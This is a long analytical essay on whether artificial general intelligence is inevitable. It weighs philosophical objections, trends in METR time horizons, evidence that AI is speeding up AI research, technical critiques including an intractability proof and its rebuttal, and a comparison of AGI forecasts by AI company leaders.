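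Bostrom's argument is better than Kurzweil's because it accounts for what could go wrong. Humanity could go extinct, or civilisation could keep collapsing and never do enough research. People might also decide to stop the research, in which case the trend would not continue and the conditions would not hold. However, Bostrom's version yields only a probability, and it gives no date without further evidence.

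In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's reasoning and relied on surveys of experts instead. Fisher and Severini suspect that his case still rests partly on their bolder argument, because many of those experts may have got their expectations from Vinge and Kurzweil. This is plausible, though it would be difficult to show how much of the experts' confidence came from those two writers.

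### Whether a machine can be intelligent at all

Searle is the best-known critic of the first premise. In a 1980 thought experiment, he imagined himself alone in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers so good that they take him for a native speaker, though he does not understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. Fisher and Severini attribute to him and another philosopher, Colin McGinn, the broader objection that intelligence arises only through biological evolution and may depend on features of living things that a machine would lack.

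The Chinese room is a much weaker objection to AGI than it first appears, because Searle grants that the answers are perfect. On most definitions of AGI, a machine that did every job without understanding any of them would still qualify. The objection carries more weight under a stricter definition. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, writes that many experts doubt whether a digital computer could ever have general intelligence, but he describes AGI as having consciousness and emotions, which makes the doubt far more reasonable.

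A defender of Searle could reply that understanding affects performance, and that a system without it will eventually get stuck. Fisher and Severini mention the "frame problem", the difficulty of picking out the facts that matter to a situation without working through an endless list of rules. This objection does concern capability, but people pick out the relevant facts with a physical organ, the brain, so a physical system can do it.

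That suggests the best argument for the premise. Suppose engineers built an electronic part that did everything a neuron does to its neighbours, and used such parts to copy a whole brain. The copy would send the same signals to the muscles as the original, so it would speak and act the same way. Searle answered that a simulated storm does not make anyone wet. That is true, but a simulated calculator does add, and intelligence, in the sense that matters for AGI, is more like adding than like raining.

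To block this reply, a critic would have to show that the brain relies on some process no machine could reproduce. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that the brain does something no computation can do, and Vinge accepted that the Singularity might never happen if Penrose or Searle was right. But even if Penrose is right, his argument would rule out only digital computers, not other kinds of machine. So the first premise looks fairly safe, though it is modest. The brain shows only that evolution could produce intelligence over billions of years, and engineers might not find a way to do it.

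### Multiplying the premises

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is 95% confident that machines can be intelligent. If they can, she gives a 70% chance that research can find the way, and if it can, an 80% chance that nobody will stop it. The probability that all three hold is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 53%. She thinks each step is likely, but the conclusion is only slightly more likely than not. To be 95% confident of the conclusion, she would need to be about 98% confident of each step if all three were equally probable.

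Someone who thinks AGI is inevitable can reply that these figures are too low, because there are many routes to AGI and plenty of time. Both points are fair. Three routes that each have a 50% chance of success give an 87.5% chance that at least one works if they are independent, but only 50% if they all depend on the same thing. Vinge's four routes are not very independent, since he wrote that three of them depend largely on better computer hardware. Two of the four, linking people to computers and improving people biologically, would produce cleverer people, not AGI.

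Time strengthens the case for inevitability more. If researchers have a 3% chance of success each year, their chance of succeeding is about 46% within 20 years and about 95% within a century. But these figures assume that AGI is possible and that the research never ends. If there is also a 1% chance each year that something permanently stops the research, such as a lasting ban or the collapse of civilisation, the chance that AGI ever arrives is only about 75%, however long one waits. A long horizon also doesn't support a company leader's claim that AGI is both certain and close.

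Arithmetic like this can also mislead in the opposite direction. A sceptic can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a probability slightly below one. The sceptic must also estimate the probability of each later step on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded. For example, once a laboratory knew how to build AGI, the incentive to build it would be much stronger and the danger much more obvious, so the chance of someone stopping it might be quite different from today's.

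### Believers and sceptics

Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". They divide both them and the sceptics into strong and weak camps:

| Camp | Position | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strong transformationalists | The transformation is inevitable | Vinge, Kurzweil, Altman |
| Weak transformationalists | It is likely, but not guaranteed | Bostrom |
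| Weak sceptics | Long-range forecasting is worthwhile, but these forecasts are wrong | Modis |
| Strong sceptics | Nobody can usefully forecast that far ahead | The philosopher Margaret Boden, the economist Daron Acemoglu |

A "strong sceptic" need not be confident that AGI is impossible. Acemoglu, for example, deliberately limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to the next ten years.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI, shows how someone can end up in the strong camp without noticing. Fisher and Severini find that in his 2023 book, *The Coming Wave*, he sometimes treats rapid growth as a property of technology itself and sometimes explains it by demand, costs and the incentives of company leaders. The first view, that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts, is known as technological determinism. If growth depends on incentives, however,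 governments can influence it through taxes, laws and subsidies.

Fisher and Severini argue that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of proof. In their view, anyone who believes that AGI is on the horizon must also believe that non-biological intelligence is feasible and recognisable, that history will go on much as before, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. The last requirement is too strict, because steady progress would be enough if researchers are already close to AGI. The list also leaves out whether people will choose to stop developing AGI, even though choice is central to Fisher and Severini's conclusion.

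They conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. A company that thinks a rival will build AGI anyway has a reason to build it first, and its rivals reason the same way. This belief can bring in money and make everyone less willing to stop, but it can't make AGI possible if it isn't. In the invented example, raising the chance that nobody stops from 80% to 95% lifts the total from 53% to about 63%, which is a real difference but still far from certainty.

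### How company leaders write about the future

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, looks at how such beliefs might spread. He compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, at about 1,000 words, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten times longer, and finds the same four moves in both. Each man distances himself from AI hype or admits that the story has a darker side, then makes enormous predictions. Each presents AI as the next step in human history. Each mentions risks without letting them change the forecast. Each also makes companies like his own seem necessary while saying almost nothing about competitors, investors or revenue.

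Barkett calls the second move "teleological naturalization", which means presenting the results of particular decisions as though history had been heading there all along. Altman traces history from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the "Intelligence Age", and sums up decades of research and investment as "deep learning worked", which leaves out the decisions to fund that work. Barkett also objects to Altman's remark that "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will", because a path suggests a destination that already exists. But Altman's list of what the path requires includes human will, which people can withhold.

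The evidence from Amodei is weaker. In the passage that Barkett relies on most, Amodei says that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". He is talking about political values, and he does not claim that even those are inevitable. The passage shows that Amodei thinks history has a direction, but not that he thinks nobody could prevent AGI.

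A close reading like Barkett's can show what a writer left out and how he made a choice look like a fact, but not whether AGI is coming. Barkett says that he is not arguing that either man is wrong, and that he has no evidence about whether readers are persuaded. He also suggests that the position of these companies pushes their leaders towards this kind of writing, since two rivals with different styles produced such similar essays. Two essays are weak evidence for this, especially when both belong to a genre that invites grand visions, and Barkett has no comparable company whose leader wrote differently.

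Barkett's method also makes it hard for an author to be judged favourably. When Amodei criticises other leaders for talking like prophets, Barkett sees this as a way to gain authority for Amodei's own predictions. When Amodei lists five things that could slow progress, including the need for data and the speed of the physical world, Barkett accepts that the analysis is genuine but thinks it serves to make the optimism look more careful. He does offer a sensible test, which is whether an admission of doubt narrows the claims that follow it, and a second reader could apply it to the same essays and disagree with him. Amodei's last line is about having an opportunity to help make this future real, and Barkett himself takes it as a sign that people still have choices to make.

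## Whether present methods lead to AGI

The argument for inevitability assumes that researchers will discover how to make machines intelligent, and many people at the AI companies think researchers largely have. The companies train a large language model on an enormous amount of text and then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Then they give the model tools and let it work as an agent. Optimists expect more scaling and steady smaller improvements to achieve AGI. Sceptics think these methods lack something essential, and a few claim to have proved that the methods can never produce it.

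No theory predicts which abilities a given amount of training will produce, so the optimists argue mainly from trends.

### Time horizons and other trends

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, publishes the best-known trend. It times skilled people on software tasks and then gives AI models the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to each model's success rates. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which its predicted success rate is 50%.

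*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces this horizon from about 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT to four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. If that rate continued, a 12-hour horizon would grow to 120 hours after one year, or three working weeks, and to 1,200 hours after two, or more than half a working year.

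The newest values are the least reliable. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so its estimated horizon of 12 hours has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Anthropic's next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached at least 16 hours, but METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks. The chart therefore can't show whether progress sped up in 2026.

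The Epoch Capabilities Index partly avoids this problem because it combines many benchmarks into one score. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the index has risen steadily for years, and that a five-point rise has corresponded to about one doubling of the 80% time horizon (the length of task that a model completes four times out of five). Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos Preview was close to the index's existing trend, even though its time horizon caused a panic. Some forecasters use the five-point rule to estimate horizons that METR can't measure. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used it to estimate 30 to 40 hours for the best current models. But nobody has checked the rule in that range, so his estimate extends two trends at once.

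The growth of time horizons may also slow because, *METR Time Horizons* argues, the fast pace depends on companies devoting a rapidly growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning. When that share is 1%, a company can increase reinforcement learning tenfold by raising its total computing power by 9%, but at 50% it needs five and a half times as much in total. The essay predicts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, though its median estimate of the time to AGI is still three years.

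Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which leaves later models almost no room to improve on that benchmark. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge have since proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A blogger's report is not enough to establish such a major result. Lean also cannot check that the statement proved is in fact the Riemann hypothesis, so mathematicians still have to confirm that. Even if they confirm it, mathematics is where one would expect these methods to work best, because software can check answers and so provide unlimited practice for reinforcement learning.

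### From test tasks to real work

Most work is harder to mark than METR's tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences between these tasks and real ones that METR's own researchers acknowledge. Software scores all of METR's tasks, the model never has to deal with other agents, resources are rarely tight, and few tasks carry a penalty for mistakes. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. Lee adds that people at work often have to find out what needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well.

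Data from OpenAI and Google suggest that this matters a great deal. Both companies have published how often their models succeed at tasks their own staff give them. Naam calculates that Google's models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes, and OpenAI's on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. On METR's chart, Mythos Preview reaches the same success rate on four-hour tasks. Estimates for newer models, based on the Epoch index, are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

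Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times programmers with general skills, and an expert who knows the code in question might be up to ten times faster. If the difference is a full factor of ten, a gap of three or four times remains.

Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. The slow rise is harder to interpret than he allows, because employees choose which tasks to hand over, and they probably choose harder ones as the models improve. The horizon could therefore rise slowly even if the models' ability were growing quickly. So OpenAI's data are good evidence that models still fail at many short tasks in practice, but weaker evidence that their ability is growing slowly.

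### AI that does AI research

Progress could also speed up through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. If this is already happening, forecasts that extrapolate from past trends might underestimate future progress.

The first evidence came from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but concedes that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Employees' opinions are even less reliable. Staff who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated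 these answers as very weak evidence because they came from quick, informal polls. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, partly for its small sample and its framing.

Even if the twelvefold gain for individuals is real, it may speed up the whole company much less, because some work doesn't get faster. Writing code more quickly doesn't shorten an experiment that takes a week to run on the company's chips, for example. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the other 45% unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about twice as fast.

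In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a private version of the same document. There, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

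METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which included unreleased models, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

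This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but the estimate depends heavily on the method. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. That drop fits Naam's suggestion that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but compute is only one input. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. According to Infobae, METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later year look fast.

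Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could serve other developers as a roadmap. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

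Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company declared the threshold met the next day, but only as a forecast based on the models it expects to build.

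A smaller METR experiment had more modest results. Volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on the record from March 2026. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two were GPT-5.5, which made training about 1% faster, and Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5% faster. People spend roughly $2,500 worth of labour on each 1%, so the best models were competitive on small budgets but fell behind on larger ones. However, the record was already highly optimised, and newer models have appeared since.

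### Whether the acceleration compounds

If each generation of AI models doubles the speed of research, progress could accelerate, stay steady or slow down, depending on how much more work each generation takes than the last. Suppose a company develops the first generation in 12 months. If every generation required the same amount of work, the next would take six months, the one after that three, and any number of them would fit into two years. But the easy improvements usually come first. If each generation needed twice as much work as the last, each would take 12 months and progress would stay steady. If each needed three times as much, the first three would take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress would slow down even though AI kept making researchers faster.

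Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Work by Bloom and colleagues on falling research productivity is a reason to doubt that it will compound so neatly. METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power and data, and saw none that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the METR investigators as saying that their view of the bottlenecks changed several times and that they are not confident in it.

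Some forecasters who study AI closely have recently underestimated how much it speeds up research. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, thezvi reports. But METR found that AI mostly assists human researchers and does little by itself. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches article otherwise very suspicious of Amodei's motives, quotes him writing on 30 November that no AI could yet develop the next generation of models by itself, though one might manage it soon. The feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI has probably started, but nobody outside the companies can say how strong it is, and perhaps nobody inside them can either.

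### Marcus on reliability

Marcus objects that a time horizon at 50% success "does not address reliable performance", which work such as preparing tax returns requires. He also notes that METR's tasks are all software development, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do most things people can do in 16 hours, such as watching a new film and discussing its plot sensibly.

He is right about both points, but reliability has been improving along with the horizon. In August 2025 GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing a three-hour task. By early 2026 Mythos Preview was completing four-hour tasks 80% of the time. The failure rate on tasks of roughly that length fell from a half to less than a fifth in well under a year. Long projects need far higher reliability, since a job with 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, succeeds only 36% of the time unless someone catches the errors. As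 Marcus says, no one has good data on 95% or 99% success, and Naam's figures from inside the companies suggest that everyday reliability is still poor.

Marcus also argues that much recent progress came from adding symbolic tools, such as programs that run and verify code, to language models. He takes this as support for "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, and as a sign that scaling alone was not enough. He may well be right about that, but the companies have already adopted these tools, so his argument now gives little reason to think their approach is wrong.

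### Chollet on memorised skills

Chollet's textbook Deep Learning with Python makes a more fundamental objection. He thinks that when LLMs appear to learn a new skill from a few examples, they are retrieving and reapplying small functions memorised in training. A neural network trained on photographs without sofas will classify a leopard-print sofa as a leopard. If LLMs have the same limitation, more data will give them more skills without making them better at handling anything truly new. On this view, LLMs may be useful but are a detour on the way to AGI.

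The 2026 results have weakened this argument more than any other. Astra scored 62.7% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 even in the less favourable harness. Chollet could reply that Astra has memorised general routines for exploring games and is only recombining them. That may be true, but people presumably also approach a new game with habits learned from old ones. If a system can recombine old skills well enough to solve most new problems, it is no longer clear what ability it lacks.

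His charge of inefficiency is better supported, because Astra trained on far more material than any person could read. An LLM could reach AGI even if another method would have got there sooner or with fewer resources. Somebody would have to build the other method to show that it would have.

### LeCun on world models

LeCun's claim that text alone won't produce human-level intelligence is hard to test with the results of 2026, because nearly all of them concern tasks that people do at a screen. A model can write excellent code and prove theorems without knowing what happens when someone pulls a tablecloth out from under the plates. ARC-AGI-3 is slightly relevant, since players have to discover the effects of their actions, but a good score in such orderly games doesn't show that a model could handle physical tasks in a real kitchen.

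LeCun's objection also matters more on some definitions of AGI than on others. It is a serious obstacle if AGI must pass Marcus's test of cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. If the definition leaves out physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues' does, a system could qualify with a fairly poor grasp of the physical world, as long as that didn't harm its other work. Calling the leading models "text only" is also less accurate than it used to be, because they already train on images as well. A robot that ran on a language model and did an ordinary day's housework in an unfamiliar house would be strong evidence against LeCun's view.

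### Hassabis's missing abilities

Hassabis thinks the present approach lacks some abilities, including continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning, but he does not reject it. Continual learning means that a system keeps acquiring skills and knowledge after its training ends, as a new employee does on the job.

Continual learning seems to be the clearest gap. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and Astra still keeps nothing from one run to the next, if Forrester is right. The harness can make up for some of this, as it did in the ARC games, and a company could keep notes for a model over months. It is unclear whether notes are enough. A new employee who wrote everything down but remembered nothing could look up the office rules, but she would probably never develop good judgement about awkward customers.

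Inconsistent reasoning has become less obvious as models have improved, but models that can solve research-level mathematics still fail at nine-minute tasks. Hassabis's list is useful because it consists of engineering problems that researchers can work on one at a time. It gives little help in predicting when AGI might arrive, because nobody knows whether continual learning needs one clever modification or a different kind of network.

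### Claims that AGI is mathematically impossible

Other critics say that the problem has no solution. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture, and that intelligence has to work in open-ended, "non-ergodic" environments, where past averages are a poor guide to the future. They also argue that leaked test questions, badly built tests and deliberate optimisation have compromised prominent benchmarks.

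The complaint about benchmarks is a reason to distrust high scores, but it can't show that a machine will never have the ability being tested. The main argument sets too high a standard. People deal with unpredictable environments every day without an exact model of them, and a machine would only have to do about as well. An AGI also wouldn't need to predict what any particular person will do next, just as one doctor doesn't need to predict another to do the same job.

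van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer something more exact, a proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is computationally intractable. A problem is tractable if some algorithm can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square. For an input of size 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them. One that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 10³⁰, which no computer will ever complete. Van Rooij and colleagues claim that their problem is "NP-hard", which means that it belongs to a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. Most computer scientists believe that none exists.

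The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than any real one. She gets perfect samples of what people do in different situations for free, and she can use any machine-learning method, present or future. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human thought is a kind of computation, so a program that behaves like a person must exist. She only has to find one below a certain size in a feasible time.

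The standard for success looks very low. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the set that people might display in situation s. Ingenia needs a program A for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is its chance of doing so by picking at random. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, where n is the length of the longest description of a situation. If there were 1,000 possible behaviours and people might display ten of them, random choice would succeed 1% of the time. Ingenia would have to do only slightly better, but according to the proof even that is not feasible.

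The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a solution to one problem would also solve another that is known to be hard:

1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method that meets this standard.
2. Take a known intractable problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of zeros and ones, each paired with one extra digit. Either some short, efficient program predicts the extra digit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which is true.
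3. Give these samples to Ingenia's method, with the strings as "situations" and the extra digits as "behaviours".
4. Test the resulting program on new samples. If it clearly beats a coin toss, the perfect program exists. If repeated attempts fail, it does not.
5. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that problem is intractable, she cannot have such a method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, and that claims that AGI is inevitable in the foreseeable future are false.

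Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof goes wrong at the third step. Ingenia was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof allows her samples to come from any source, as long as a computer can generate them efficiently. Human behaviour has far more structure than that. For instance, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. A method could use this structure to learn from people and still fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance.

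He supports this by showing that the same argument would lead to false conclusions. Nothing in the mathematics depends on the data coming from people, so replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs" would prove that no machine can learn to classify ImageNet, a well-known collection of images. Neural networks learned to do that more than a decade ago. The argument would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

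One way to repair the proof would be to find some part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as the worst cases. People can carry out encryption by hand, for example, and no learner can predict the output of a good cipher without the secret key. But a machine doesn't need to break ciphers to match people, who can't break them either. Guerzhoy also notes that people usually do long calculations on paper, and that seeing the intermediate steps might make their behaviour much easier to learn. A successful repair would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

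Any repair would also have to deal with "inductive biases", the assumptions built into a learning method that make some patterns easier for it to find. Networks designed for images learn them well because their structure suits images. Children learn to behave like people from very little data, presumably because evolution gave them suitable biases. A system with the right starting point can therefore learn this way, but engineers may not find one.

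The part of the theorem that survives is that no fast method can learn everything a fast program can do, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Neerlandistiek (2024) rightly describes the result as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", but engineers make such assumptions all the time. The theorem also covers only learning to imitate people from examples, while reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the right answer, whether or not a person would have found it the same way.

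Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour *is* learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. The right biases may be so hard to find that no one ever finds them.

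## What AI leaders have predicted, and why their dates differ

Hindustan Times' *Safety vs speed* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that "we might be six to 12 months away" from a model that "may" do everything software engineers do, from start to finish. Kahn, reporting from Davos the same week, wrote that Amodei expected AI to replace the work of all software developers within a year. Kahn's summary leaves out "might" and "may", so a reader who saw only the summary would think Amodei had made a much bolder forecast.

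Predictions about AGI often reach the public second-hand like this. Altman made his prediction of August 2026 in an interview with TIME, which ZN.ua's *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ* summarises in Ukrainian. He made his next two statements on stage, first at an energy conference in Abu Dhabi, which The National's *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026) covered, and then at a conference run by Amazon's cloud business, which Business Standard (2026) reported. Brockman gave an interview in April for Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* and briefed reporters in September, when OpenAI released Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) and Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) describe that briefing.

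Marcus published his forecast himself in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026). Some other statements are less well sourced. NDTV repeats Musk's prediction of 2024 without saying where he made it, Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) takes a claim by Amodei from another outlet, and Fortune (2025) quotes only one word from Andrew Ng, an AI researcher.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Meaning of AGI | Source |
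|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 2024 | "Probably next year, within two years" | Smarter than the smartest human | NDTV |
| Amodei | January 2025 | Within two to three years | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | Free Press Journal |
| Ng | 2025 | AGI is "overhyped"; no date | None given | Fortune |
| Amodei | January 2026 | By 2026 or 2027 | Describes an ability instead: Nobel laureate level in many fields | Hindustan Times |
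| LeCun | January 2026 | Training LLMs will never get there; no date | Human-level intelligence | Kahn |
| Brockman | April 2026 | Text models will get there; no date | None given | Big Technology |
| Marcus | Mid-2026 | Not this decade | Every cognitive ability that people have | Marcus |
| Altman | August 2026 | OpenAI will have it internally by the end of the year | A system that invents something new and important | ZN.ua |
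| Brockman | September 2026 | He personally believes OpenAI has reached it | A "gray, fuzzy thing" | Axios, Siegler |
| Altman | November 2026 | AI is now "mostly smarter" than the best scientists; no date for AGI | None given | The National |
| Altman | December 2026 | The next models will be the smartest thing humanity knows of; no date for AGI | None given | Business Standard |

Five of these eleven statements have no date. Altman's claims grew more impressive over the autumn, but he stopped giving a date. Information Age reports that around the time of Astra's release he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast and suggested that it was "sort of" here or "close, at least". His phrase "mostly smarter" than the best scientists sounds like more than AGI, but in the same talk he said that AI could do "a lot of parts" of white-collar jobs, according to Daily Sabah's *AI models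 smarter than brightest scientists*. Doing many parts of a job falls well short of the standard in OpenAI's charter. A firm still needs its accountant if software does nine steps of a tax return and she has to do the tenth.

### The exchange at Davos

Amodei and Hassabis appeared together at Davos in a session called "The Day After AGI". Amodei stood by his prediction that a model would reach the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields by 2026 or 2027. He admitted that the exact date was hard to know, but did not think it would "turn out to be that far off". He expected AI to speed up its own development. He said that Anthropic's engineers already let Claude write their code and then edited it, and that once a model could do the whole job, the question would be "how fast that loop closes". Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030.

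Hassabis also said that a slightly slower pace would be good, because society needs time to get this right. Amodei answered, "I prefer your timelines, that I'll concede," but he did not change his own forecast.

The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, suggested that the companies could slow down. Amodei said they couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. But if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the competition would be "between me and Demis", and he was very confident that the two of them could work it out. His early date therefore depends partly on a political judgement that nobody will slow down. He also thought governments could change the race, which doesn't fit the claim that AGI will come whatever people decide.

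### Hassabis's changing dates

Hassabis has given many dates for AGI, and his record shows how much a prediction depends on its exact wording. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, published an early estimate. Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü* reports another from mid-2025. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) covers the latest, which he gave to The Wall Street Journal's magazine.

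| Date | Statement | Years implied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | "Probably three to five years away" | 2028–2030 | Kantrowitz |
| Mid-2025 | Perhaps a 50% chance within five to ten years | 2030–2035 | Yeniçağ |
| December 2025 | Could be five to ten years away | 2030–2035 | Tom's Guide |
| January 2026, with Amodei | 50% chance by 2030 | Even odds by 2030 | Hindustan Times |
| January 2026, later that week | "5 to 10 years away" | 2031–2036 | Marcus |
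| May 2026, after a Google conference | 2029 or 2030 | 2029–2030 | NDTV |
| Late May 2026, at Stanford | "2030 plus or minus a year" | 2029–2031 | Marcus |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 | Tom's Guide |

His estimate moved later during 2025 and then came back to roughly where it started. In January 2025 he said three to five years, which meant 2028 to 2030, and his latest range is 2028 to 2029. Reporters usually describe him as a cautious man whose estimate has steadily shortened. He said in October, "I'm updating nearer and nearer," and that has been true since December 2025. Free Press Journal notes that outlets cite different earlier figures and that the exact path is disputed.

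Some of the movement comes from wording. "Five to ten years" on its own sounds as if AGI will almost certainly exist by 2035, but in mid-2025 he gave only about a 50% chance of it arriving within that period. If his December estimate was shorthand for the same view, it was much more cautious than it sounded.

The two statements from Davos are harder to reconcile. In the first, he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. In the second, he said five to ten years, which from January 2026 means 2031 to 2036 and leaves out the period to which he had given that 50% chance. He may have been using a stricter definition the second time. In the transcript that Marcus reproduces, he had just added "physical intelligence" to his requirements and said that robots were still a long way from it. The first figure is also uncertain, because Kahn reports him saying "within the decade", which could mean by 2030 or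 within ten years.

The October range spans only a year and was reported without a probability. The Tom's Guide headline, "could arrive by 2028", uses the early end. Hassabis was more optimistic partly because AI agents had improved, and in May he had described them as practice for AGI. But in April he still counted continual learning among the unsolved problems. He has also acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology seriously. He may believe what he says, but a date meant partly as a warning can differ from a private best guess.

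### Definitions

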